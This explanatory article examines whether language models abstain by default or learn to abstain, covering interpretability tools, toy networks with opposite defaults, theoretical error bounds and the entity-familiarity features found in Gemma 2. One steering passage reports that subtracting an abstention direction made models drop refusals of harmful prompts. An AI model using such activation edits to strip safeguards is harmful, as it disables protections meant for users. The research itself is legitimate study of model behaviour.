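# Whether abstaining is internally simpler than confabulating in neural networks

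## Abstaining, confabulating and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked about something it never learned, such as the birth date of an obscure or non-existent person, it may reply that it does not know, or it may supply a date. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 about Wilson Brown, a made-up athlete, and it declined to answer. After they strengthened one of the model's internal signals, it answered with invented details.

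The same network can abstain or confabulate, so some internal computation must determine which it does. Researchers disagree about how that computation works. In one account, abstaining is the simple default, and a model confabulates when something overrides it. In the other, answering is the default, and a model abstains selectively only after being trained to. The best-known evidence for the first account is a circuit that the AI company Anthropic traced in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, while studies of other models point toward the second.

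### Abstention, confabulation and neighbouring terms

Abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or information an answer would need, as when it says "I don't know." The model may never have learned some fact, or the question may leave out a necessary quantity or rest on a false premise. A safety refusal looks similar, but the model declines because the request is harmful, whatever it knows. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. Other work uses the term more loosely. For example, *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, also counts refusals over potential harm as abstention. The broader definition suits a study of how often chatbots decline, but it is less useful for a question about missing knowledge, since a model may decline to describe a poison that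 it could describe in detail.

Confabulation is a fluent, specific answer that the model's knowledge does not support. The word comes from psychiatry, where it describes patients, often with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, who fill gaps in memory with false details without noticing. Most papers on language models say "hallucination" instead. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued against this because a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. "Confabulation" implies neither perception nor an intent to deceive, though they granted that fewer people know the word. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term is more considerate of people with mental illness, but notes that both words liken software to patients and that many researchers use them interchangeably. According to de Boer,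 Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, the likeness holds for observable behaviour but not for the underlying mechanisms.

A more practical objection to the word "hallucination" is that it covers too much. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Some of the others could count an "I don't know" and an invented date as the same failure, so their results can't be used to compare abstaining with confabulating.

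An ordinary error differs from a confabulation because the model's knowledge supports the wrong answer. If the training text repeats a popular misconception, the model will repeat it too. De Boer and colleagues call such a model misinformed. A mechanism that responds to missing knowledge would not be triggered here, because the model has learned an answer, though a false one. A lie also differs from a confabulation, since it requires the model to have the right answer or at least a belief about it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. It defines a belief as the answer that the model gives consistently under neutral questioning. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise uses the word "lie" only for questions whose true answer the model knows.

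These distinctions are hard to apply. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, identify confabulations by their arbitrariness. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues use a stricter test, and reserve "confabulation" for questions on which no rewording, instruction or sampling setting brings out the right answer. If any of them does, they treat the knowledge as accessible and call the error a "semantic illusion". By that test the sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because the model sometimes answered correctly. The definitions disagree because each infers what a model knows from its behaviour, and nobody can verify that inference from outside. Correct answers can also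 mislead, because models sometimes guess right without knowing the answer, as Kazei (2026) points out in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*.

### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from one token position to another. An MLP sublayer (for "multi-layer perceptron", a small network of its own) then works on each position separately, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place, so a running total, the residual stream, passes up through the model at every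 position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer and $h_\ell$ the stream that leaves it. Apart from a rescaling step that the formula omits, the final vector is the starting vector plus every contribution along the way. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component added to a given outcome. In questions about a player or a song, Ferrando and colleagues found that early heads in Gemma 2 gather the pieces of the name at its last token. Later heads move facts about that person or song from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer starts.

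At that last position, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model that Kazei studied, has 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Abstaining and confabulating therefore diverge early, when a token that opens an apology gets a higher or lower logit than one that opens a date or a name. This is why Kazei reads the residual stream just before the first token.

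Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next token across a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training covers all later training, both fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a higher score. Developers often use post-training to teach models to abstain. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, describes including data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations.

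### Instruments and their limits

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Interpretable properties often correspond to directions in the space of activations, and researchers call such a direction a feature. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the presence of some concept and that changing the feature alter the behaviour tied to that concept. Much of the disagreement about abstention is over evidence that meets only one of these requirements.

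A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to abstain or give a wrong answer. It can establish only that the activations predict the property. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues report 0.790 for their detector of wrong answers, which means it ranks about 79 in 100 such pairs correctly. Kazei's probe for distinguishing abstentions from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.944.

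A probe may score well by detecting features of the question rather than the model's state of knowledge. On Kazei's 784 questions, all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions came on questions about events after its training data ended, so a probe could do well by detecting recent dates. Kazei therefore compared every probe with classifiers that used only features of the question. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the activations added at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. Even when a probe clearly beats such a baseline, the result does not show whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

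Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. They rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_j$ are the directions, and nearly all the strengths $z_j$ are zero on any one input. Researchers inspect the texts on which a feature is active and then give it a name, such as "unknown name". For Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 features, 32 for each dimension of the residual stream.

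Their results give grounds for caution. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far rarer than others. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variance in the data. On real models, autoencoders with key parts frozen at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a more favorable explanation for many such failures. If a concept occupies a curved surface in activation space, each feature covers one patch of it, and the mistake is to interpret features one at a time. Under either explanation, a feature's label is a guess until someone tests it by intervening on the feature.

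An autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. Transcoders address this by learning to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input through a few active features. A trained transcoder can then replace the sublayer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLP sublayers with transcoders and used the result to draw attribution graphs, each covering one prompt. A graph's nodes are active features, input tokens and candidate outputs, and its edges show how much each node raised or lowered the next. An edge's value is the source feature's activation multiplied by a connection weight. The full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them to about a tenth of their nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

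This kind of graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Correction terms make the outputs match exactly for any single prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why an attention head drew on one token rather than another.

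A more important limitation for studying abstention is that the graphs show only active features. If a familiar name has suppressed a "can't answer" feature, that feature is missing from the graph, even though its suppression explains why the model answered. Ameisen and colleagues got round this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and keeping every feature that was active in either. They use the graphs to form hypotheses, which they then test on the original model.

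Those tests are interventions, and only interventions give causal evidence. In ablation, researchers remove a component or a direction and record what changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction $d$ to the activations, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A direction is necessary for abstaining on the tested prompts if ablating it makes abstentions vanish, and sufficient, at least at the strength used, if adding it produces them. Neither result shows that the direction is the whole mechanism. Other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, and Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

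A weakness of many steering experiments is the size of the vector they add. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. Adding such a long vector can move the activations outside the range that the model normally produces, which degrades its text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the same trade-off, with small shifts adjusting behaviour and large ones making the rest of the network unreliable. As a control, researchers can add equally long vectors in random directions. If those do not cause abstention, disruption alone is unlikely to explain why the steering vector does.

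Lim and colleagues used steering, with a random control, to compare abstention with safety refusal in three open models. They derived one direction from unanswerable questions and another from harmful requests, and ruled out any setting that garbled more than 10% of outputs. They chose strengths of 65% of the typical activation length in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, and 5% in Gemma 3. The two directions overlapped only in part and led to different replies. On a trivia question whose answer is Cleopatra, steering Llama 3.1 with the abstention direction produced a denial that there was any record of such a person, while steering with the safety direction produced a reply that it could not provide that information. When the researchers subtracted the abstention direction, the models stopped refusing 72 to 100% of harmful prompts. Removing the part that overlapped with the safety direction weakened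 this effect in two of the three models but did not eliminate it.

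## What "simpler" and "default" mean, and what two accounts predict

Lim and colleagues made models abstain by adding a single direction to their activations. This result does not settle whether abstaining is simpler than confabulating, because researchers use "simpler" in at least four ways. "Default" is also ambiguous, and two networks with opposite defaults can give identical replies.

### Four senses of "simpler"

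A behaviour may be simpler because it uses fewer parameters or fewer directions in activation space. Both counts have been low for abstention. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models to a median of 5.2% of their attention heads and MLP sublayers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) derived separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values. Steering with one direction also changed how often models abstained for the other reasons, which suggests that the directions share a component. But these counts cover only the mechanism that switches between answering and abstaining, not the computation that determines which to do. One direction may carry an "unknown name" signal to the output, while thousands of weights in earlier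 layers compute that signal.

A behaviour may also be simpler because it takes less computation per question. A standard transformer does nearly the same arithmetic for every token, whether the token begins an apology or a date, so abstaining saves almost no computation within a single pass through the layers. The total depends on the number of passes. A short apology takes fewer tokens than an invented biography, but a model that samples ten answers and compares them before replying does about ten times as much computation as one that samples a single answer.

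A third sense of "simpler" is needing fewer training examples. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that receives one input at a time and must either predict the output correctly or reply "I don't know", after which it sees the true output. A wrong prediction counts as failure, and the learner may abstain only a limited number of times. If such a learner instead guesses wherever it would have abstained, it always answers and makes no more mistakes than it would have made abstentions. Converting a learner that always answers into one that abstains can require exponentially more examples. Suppose the learner must discover a rule that is true only when certain of $n$ yes-or-no conditions all hold. A guesser that answers "false" when unsure learns the rule with at most $n + 1$ mistakes, while the abstaining learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions.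 With 40 conditions, the guesser makes at most 41 mistakes, while the abstaining learner may need roughly a million abstentions.

In their setting, an adversary chooses the inputs and the learner may almost never err. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, instead penalizes errors. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-t/(1-t)$, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least $t$. For questions with two possible answers, the option to abstain doesn't help up to $t = 1/2$, since a coin flip does at least as well. At $t = 0.9$ it can reduce the expected loss by at most a factor of five, and the actual reduction depends on what the learner is learning. It grows in proportion to the error penalty for a rule with a single cut-off, but for a rule that picks out an interval it stays roughly constant however large the penalty, once examples are plentiful.

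Most questions that people ask language models have many possible answers, so a blind guess is much less likely to be right. A randomly guessed birthday is right one time in 365, so abstaining is better than guessing at any $t$ above 1/365. Neither theory gives the number of examples that a pretrained network needs, because the network may already contain a signal of which questions it can answer correctly.

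Finally, a behaviour may be simpler because pretraining already favours it, so developers have little to add. The tendency of networks to drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs would count as this kind of simplicity if that output were an abstention. A behaviour can be simpler in one of these four senses but not in another. A gate might consist of one direction and add no computation per question, yet take many examples to train.

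### Three policies and the cost of a gate

A model can always answer, always abstain, or abstain selectively. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) writes a selective model as a pair $(F, g)$, in which $F$ produces an answer and $g$ decides whether to give it. A model that always answers or always abstains doesn't need $g$, because the decision never changes. Always abstaining is the simplest policy, since the model doesn't need $F$ either and can output the same abstention every time.

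In that trivial sense abstaining is simpler than confabulating, but such a model would not be useful. Honest abstention requires a $g$ that varies with whether the model can answer the question. Confabulation needs only the $F$ that the model already uses for questions it can answer. Honest abstention therefore adds the complexity of the gate.

The simplest algorithm that Li and colleagues describe keeps a table with "I don't know" beside every input and replaces an entry only after seeing the correct output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, which combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Both systems abstain by default, and the gate adds little complexity because a missing entry is easy to detect.

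Unlike a table, a neural network has no blank entries for names it doesn't know. It processes an invented name with the same weights as a famous one, and it can produce a date from the resulting vector. For abstaining to be as simple as it is in a table, the network needs an internal signal that marks a name as unknown, as a blank entry does. Whether pretraining produces such a signal is an empirical question.

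### Two networks with the same behaviour and opposite defaults

Suppose a network computes an abstain score and answers whenever the score is below 1. Let $k$ be the strength of a familiarity feature and $u$ the strength of an unfamiliarity feature, each between 0 and 1. Networks A and B compute their scores differently:

$$s_A = 3 - 4k, \qquad s_B = -1 + 4u$$

On ordinary prompts, a name is unfamiliar to the extent that it is not familiar, so $u = 1 - k$. Substituting this into B's formula gives $-1 + 4(1 - k) = 3 - 4k$, which is A's formula. The two networks therefore give the same output on every ordinary prompt. Their outputs differ only if a researcher directly sets the features to a combination that does not occur naturally.

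| Case | $k$ | $u$ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name | 1 | 0 | score −1, answers | score −1, answers |
| Invented name | 0 | 1 | score 3, abstains | score 3, abstains |
| Both features deleted | 0 | 0 | score 3, abstains | score −1, answers |
| Both features forced on | 1 | 1 | score −1, answers | score 3, abstains |

A network's default is what it does when both its familiarity and unfamiliarity features are deleted. Network A abstains unless the familiarity feature stops it, and network B answers unless the unfamiliarity feature stops it. Researchers cannot tell from a model's ordinary replies which kind of network it is, however many they record.

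The choice of intervention also matters. Setting $k$ to zero on a famous name makes A abstain and leaves B unchanged, while setting $u$ to zero on an invented name makes B answer and leaves A unchanged. Many experimenters instead replace a feature with its average value, which would hide this difference. If 80% of names are familiar, the averages are $k = 0.8$ and $u = 0.2$, and both networks score −0.2. Averages preserve the relation $u = 1 - k$, so they cannot separate A from B. Setting a feature to zero can separate them if zero means the feature is absent. This is plausible for a sparse autoencoder's features, which are inactive on most inputs, but less so for an arbitrary direction.

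Real networks may also lie between the two. Every score of the form

$$s = (3 - b) - (4 - b)k + bu, \qquad 0 \le b \le 4$$

produces the same ordinary behaviour. At $b = 0$ it is network A, and at $b = 4$ it is network B. With both features deleted the score is $3 - b$, so the network abstains if $b$ is at most 2 and answers otherwise. A model near the middle has a default so weak that a small disturbance could reverse it.

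Networks A and B are equally simple, since each has one constant and one weight. Evidence that a model abstains by default is therefore not evidence that abstaining is simpler. A model's default can also differ from its most common behaviour. Network A abstains by default, but if nine in ten questions concern familiar names, it answers nine in ten. Nguyen and colleagues found that components pushing towards an answer tend to act earlier than those pushing towards abstention, but this order doesn't show which behaviour is the default, because the constant in either formula could come from any layer.

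The constant may also depend on the kind of text. A model could add the 3 only when a prompt is laid out as a conversation with an assistant. It would then abstain by default in those conversations but answer by default when continuing a news article.

### Whether pretraining favours abstention

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model to produce errors even if its training text contains none. They divide the plausible responses to each prompt $c$ into valid responses, $V_c$, and errors, $E_c$, and count "I don't know" as valid. They assume that the training text contains only valid responses, though false statements in real text would add to the errors.

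Their next step is to treat the language model as a classifier. It labels a response valid if it gives that response a probability above $1/\min_c |E_c|$, and otherwise labels it an error. The test set is half training text and half randomly chosen errors. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the rate at which this classifier mislabels responses ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ is the rate at which the model itself generates errors, then

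$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and the share of training text those responses make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelled response separately. An error that the classifier accepts has a high probability, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. A valid response that the classifier rejects has a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model must assign about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid responses can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

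The inequality forces errors only if $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model gave the responses above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling them all by a common factor would reduce its prediction loss, and training would tend to make that change. A model that always abstains can satisfy the inequality without making errors because it is badly calibrated. If the training text answers 90% of questions, this model has a $\delta$ of 0.9, and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining does not produce this model because the model predicts text very poorly.

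The last premise is that some facts are arbitrary. Nothing about a stranger's name reveals their birthday, so no learner can distinguish the right date from the wrong ones without having seen it. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\mathrm{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the fraction of them whose question receives an answer exactly once in the data. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much of the subject the data missed altogether, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 20% of birthday examples are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so with a billion examples the error rate is at least about 18.9%. With a million examples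 the guarantee drops to about 7.7%, because the third term is then much larger.

They also describe a calibrated learner that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer it sees. On a question it has never seen answered, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks a date at random. If the text responds to 10% of birthday questions with "I don't know", so does the learner, even for birthdays it has memorised. If writers give that response more often for obscure people, the learner will too, but because it copies the text, not because it lacks the answer. Pretraining of this kind therefore favours abstaining at the rate found in text, rather than always or never, and that rate need not depend on which answers the model has learned.

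The argument has several limits. Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models, since post-training can move a model away from calibration. They attribute the confabulation that remains after post-training mainly to tests that reward guessing. The arbitrary-facts premise also leaves out much of what models get wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data, such as the details of published books and articles. A bound based on facts that appear only once therefore cannot account for invented references, which are among the most notorious confabulations. The 2025 analysis attributes other errors to causes such as models that fit the data poorly.

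*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the earlier bound. That bound is uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probable those statements are. It also requires unseen statements to be about equally likely to be true, to within a fixed factor. Real facts are often less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, a person's name gives some indication of their country and decade of birth, and a model that uses such patterns can guess better than chance.

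The theory's most important limitation for the dispute over mechanisms is that it does not cover what happens inside the network. It applies to any architecture and constrains only the output probabilities. A base model could contain an accurate signal of unfamiliarity and still satisfy the bound if it used that signal to choose a plausible guess instead of abstaining. The argument is good evidence that base models will confabulate about rare facts, but it is not evidence that they lack the components needed for a gate.

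### Whether calibration makes abstaining cheap

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published alongside the preprint, is more hopeful. It argues that a model can abstain well without having the right answer, as long as it can estimate how likely its own answer is to be right, and that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. For example, even a small model with no knowledge of Māori can say that it doesn't know when asked a question in Māori.

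The claim about calibration is correct and easy to demonstrate. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that gives every response the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero, even if it has learned nothing about the language. Santosh Vempala, a coauthor of the preprint, similarly said in a discussion published by the software company Arize that a forecaster who always gives the average probability is calibrated.

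This is also the argument's weakness. Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions and assigns each of its answers a confidence of 0.6, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If it is told to answer only when at least 75% confident, it abstains on all 1,000 questions and withholds 600 correct answers. With a 50% threshold, it answers them all and makes 400 errors. Its confidence is the same whether or not it can answer a question, so it has an AUROC of 0.5 and no working gate. Calibration is easy in this example because it doesn't require the model to tell these questions apart, as selective abstention does.

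The Māori example avoids the difficulty because the model has learned no Māori, and the language of the question is enough to show that it can't answer. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with some knowledge of Māori has to determine its confidence. Questions about people, places and books are usually like this second case, because a model has learned a lot about some of these subjects, a little about others and nothing about the rest.

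Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that deciding whether one is certain enough to answer takes more computation than guessing, and that cheaper hardware would not remove the difference. This is true of methods such as the detector by Farquhar and colleagues, which compares several sampled answers to the same question. But a gate might add almost no computation per question if it used a signal the network already computes in producing its first token. The work would then be in acquiring the signal and training the model to act on it.

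### Predictions of the accounts

On the default account, assistants resemble network A and need little training to do so. On the learned-capability account, they resemble network B, and training has to build the response to unfamiliarity. On a mixed account, pretraining supplies the signals $k$ and $u$ because they help to predict text, and post-training sets the constant and the weights that turn these signals into a decision to answer or abstain. The mixed account is compatible with either default.

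| Point of comparison | Cheap default | Learned capability | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to teach selective abstention | Few | Many, of many kinds | Few where pretraining supplies a signal, many elsewhere |
| Transfer to new kinds of unanswerable question | Broad, unless something in the question looks familiar | Narrow | As broad as the pretrained signal |
| Deleting the familiarity signal | The model abstains even when it could answer | The model answers even about invented names | Either, depending on post-training |
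| Later training that never rewards abstention | Abstention survives on unfamiliar questions | Abstention fades and needs teaching again | Abstention fades, but the signal remains and a few examples restore it |
| Base models | Lean towards abstaining on unfamiliar names | Confabulate | Confabulate, although their activations register unfamiliarity |

The number of training examples needed to teach abstention is informative only if the model also keeps answering what it knows. A handful of examples might teach it to apologise in response to every question, which requires no gate. Tests of transfer need questions that differ in kind as well as in subject. If training on invented athletes also produces abstention on invented songs, a general signal for unfamiliar names would explain it, and the account would only need pretraining to have supplied that signal. An arithmetic problem that leaves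 out a necessary quantity is a harder test, because every word in it may be familiar. Under the simple-default account, the model would abstain on such a problem only if nothing in it triggered the override.

Deleting the signal is the most direct way to tell A from B, but it cannot test the mixed account, which allows both outcomes. Training that sometimes rewards guesses but never rewards abstention can also be ambiguous, because it may reduce the constant 3 in network A until the default disappears. A decline in abstention would then fit all three accounts. Better evidence would be how quickly abstention returns and whether a probe could still detect unfamiliarity before it does.

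The weakest part of the simple-default account is its prediction about base models, given the bound on errors after pretraining. Its defenders can restrict the account to assistants, where abstaining may well be the fallback. But they would then concede that post-training installed the default, so pretraining did not favour abstention. They could still maintain that the gate is small or takes few examples to train.

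Ferrando and colleagues provide evidence for the mixed account. They used autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to identify features for known and unknown entities, then used those features to steer the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, well above the average for ten random features. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to that feature's direction, it abstained much less often. They concluded that fine-tuning had probably repurposed an existing mechanism.

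Network B would show the second result if it lost $u$. The result does not rule out a weaker contribution from $k$, and strengthening the known-entity feature did reduce abstention slightly. The effects were also smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose their features by studying the base model, so they could show that the chat model responds to an inherited signal, but they could not have found a signal that post-training had created.

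## How networks register that a name is familiar

The mixed account assumes that pretraining gives a network signals of familiarity and unfamiliarity. Image classifiers, for example, can develop such a signal without being trained to produce it.

### Weak responses to unfamiliar images

A classifier that has learned a fixed list of categories will sooner or later meet something that isn't on the list, such as a newly discovered species. A simple way to catch these cases is to look at the classifier's highest logit and treat the image as novel if that score is low. In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed an explanation of why this works, which they called the familiarity hypothesis. The classifier's score for category $c$ is

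$$\ell_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\, z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ just before the output and $w_{c,j}$ is the weight that category $c$ gives it. Training produces features that respond to parts and patterns of the known categories. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of them, so the highest score tends to be lower. According to the hypothesis, the classifier mainly detects that familiar features are missing, not that new ones are present.

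Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Images from those six categories strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images from the other four. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to find which features responded to objects rather than backgrounds. Features that normally respond to the object and raise its score accounted for nearly all the variation in how novel an image seemed.

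A detector that works this way makes predictable mistakes. Hiding part of a familiar object should make it seem novel. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling known categories from novel ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to chance. A familiar object beside a novel one should keep the familiarity score high, so that the detector misses the novel object. Dietterich and Guyer also expected attackers to be able to raise the score on purpose. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examines this weakness. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one it has learned. A language model could make the same mistake with an invented name that resembles a famous one.

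### Drift towards a constant output

If an unfamiliar input activates few features, something else has to determine the output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the output often approaches a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best single output the network could give if it had to ignore its input,

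$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

where the $y_i$ are the correct outputs for the $N$ training examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. For an ordinary classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data.

They observed the drift on eight datasets, mostly of images, but also of product reviews, for which they used a small transformer. They looked for the cause in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed bias. The weights respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs occupy, and unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them. The products therefore shrink in the later layers until the biases dominate. The researchers calculated what a network would output from the biases in its later layers alone, and the result was close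 to $f^*_{\text{constant}}$. The pattern had exceptions, including images that an attacker had altered to fool the network.

This mechanism would fit the view that abstaining is a simple default. In network A, the score for abstaining was $3 - 4k$, so the constant favoured abstaining and familiarity lowered the score. A network whose biases favoured abstaining would behave the same way without needing a feature for unfamiliarity.

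However, the constant output is whatever best fits the training data, which may not be an abstention. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and abstaining earned nothing. One network learned to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common categories, always naming the same one earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ points, so the constant output favours abstaining. This network abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier did about as well on familiar images but almost never abstained on noisy ones, because "abstain" was never the correct label in its training data.

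A base model resembles the ordinary classifier. If it had to ignore the prompt, its best prediction would be the frequency of each token in its training text, and the most frequent tokens are common words and punctuation, not the opening of an apology. By the same reasoning, a model fine-tuned only on answered questions would drift towards a typical answer. Kang and other colleagues later tested this idea in language models. The drift may also be weak for the questions that matter here. A question about an invented athlete consists of ordinary words and a plausible name, so it is much closer to the training data than a noisy photograph is. Detecting that such a name is unfamiliar probably requires a more specific mechanism than a general weakening of activity.

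### Features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues found more specific signals of this kind in Gemma 2. They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the base model complete statements about them, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are imperfect, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail only on the few the researchers chose.

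They then read the residual stream at the last token of each name. For feature $j$ in layer $l$, they calculated a separation score,

$$s^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{known}}_{l,j}$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of names in that group on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on every unknown name and no known name scores 1. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. To find features that work for names of every type, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

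The best unknown-entity feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". All three closely resemble famous names, so the model avoided Lang's familiarity trap in these cases. The feature was less reliable on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. It was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, and its counterparts on 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity features were active on 6%, 22% and 13% of the titles, respectively. Some new titles may resemble old ones or consist of everyday phrases, but a gate that relied on this feature alone would miss many unknown songs.

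Ferrando and colleagues also checked whether the features were just responding to surprising tokens, since the tokens in an unfamiliar name are harder to predict from the preceding text. They found almost no relationship on ordinary web text, where the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token was at most 0.067 in any of the three models.

Features for the broader property of answerability have been less consistent. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether Gemma 2 features could identify answerable questions across a range of datasets. The features transferred inconsistently, and ordinary probes also varied widely in how well they performed on new data. A feature that generalises from athletes to songs may therefore fail on questions that are unanswerable for other reasons.

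### What the features do to answers

These features were found in the base model, so pretraining must have produced them, but they also control abstention in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues applied steering at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model almost always abstain on questions about players, films, cities and songs, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

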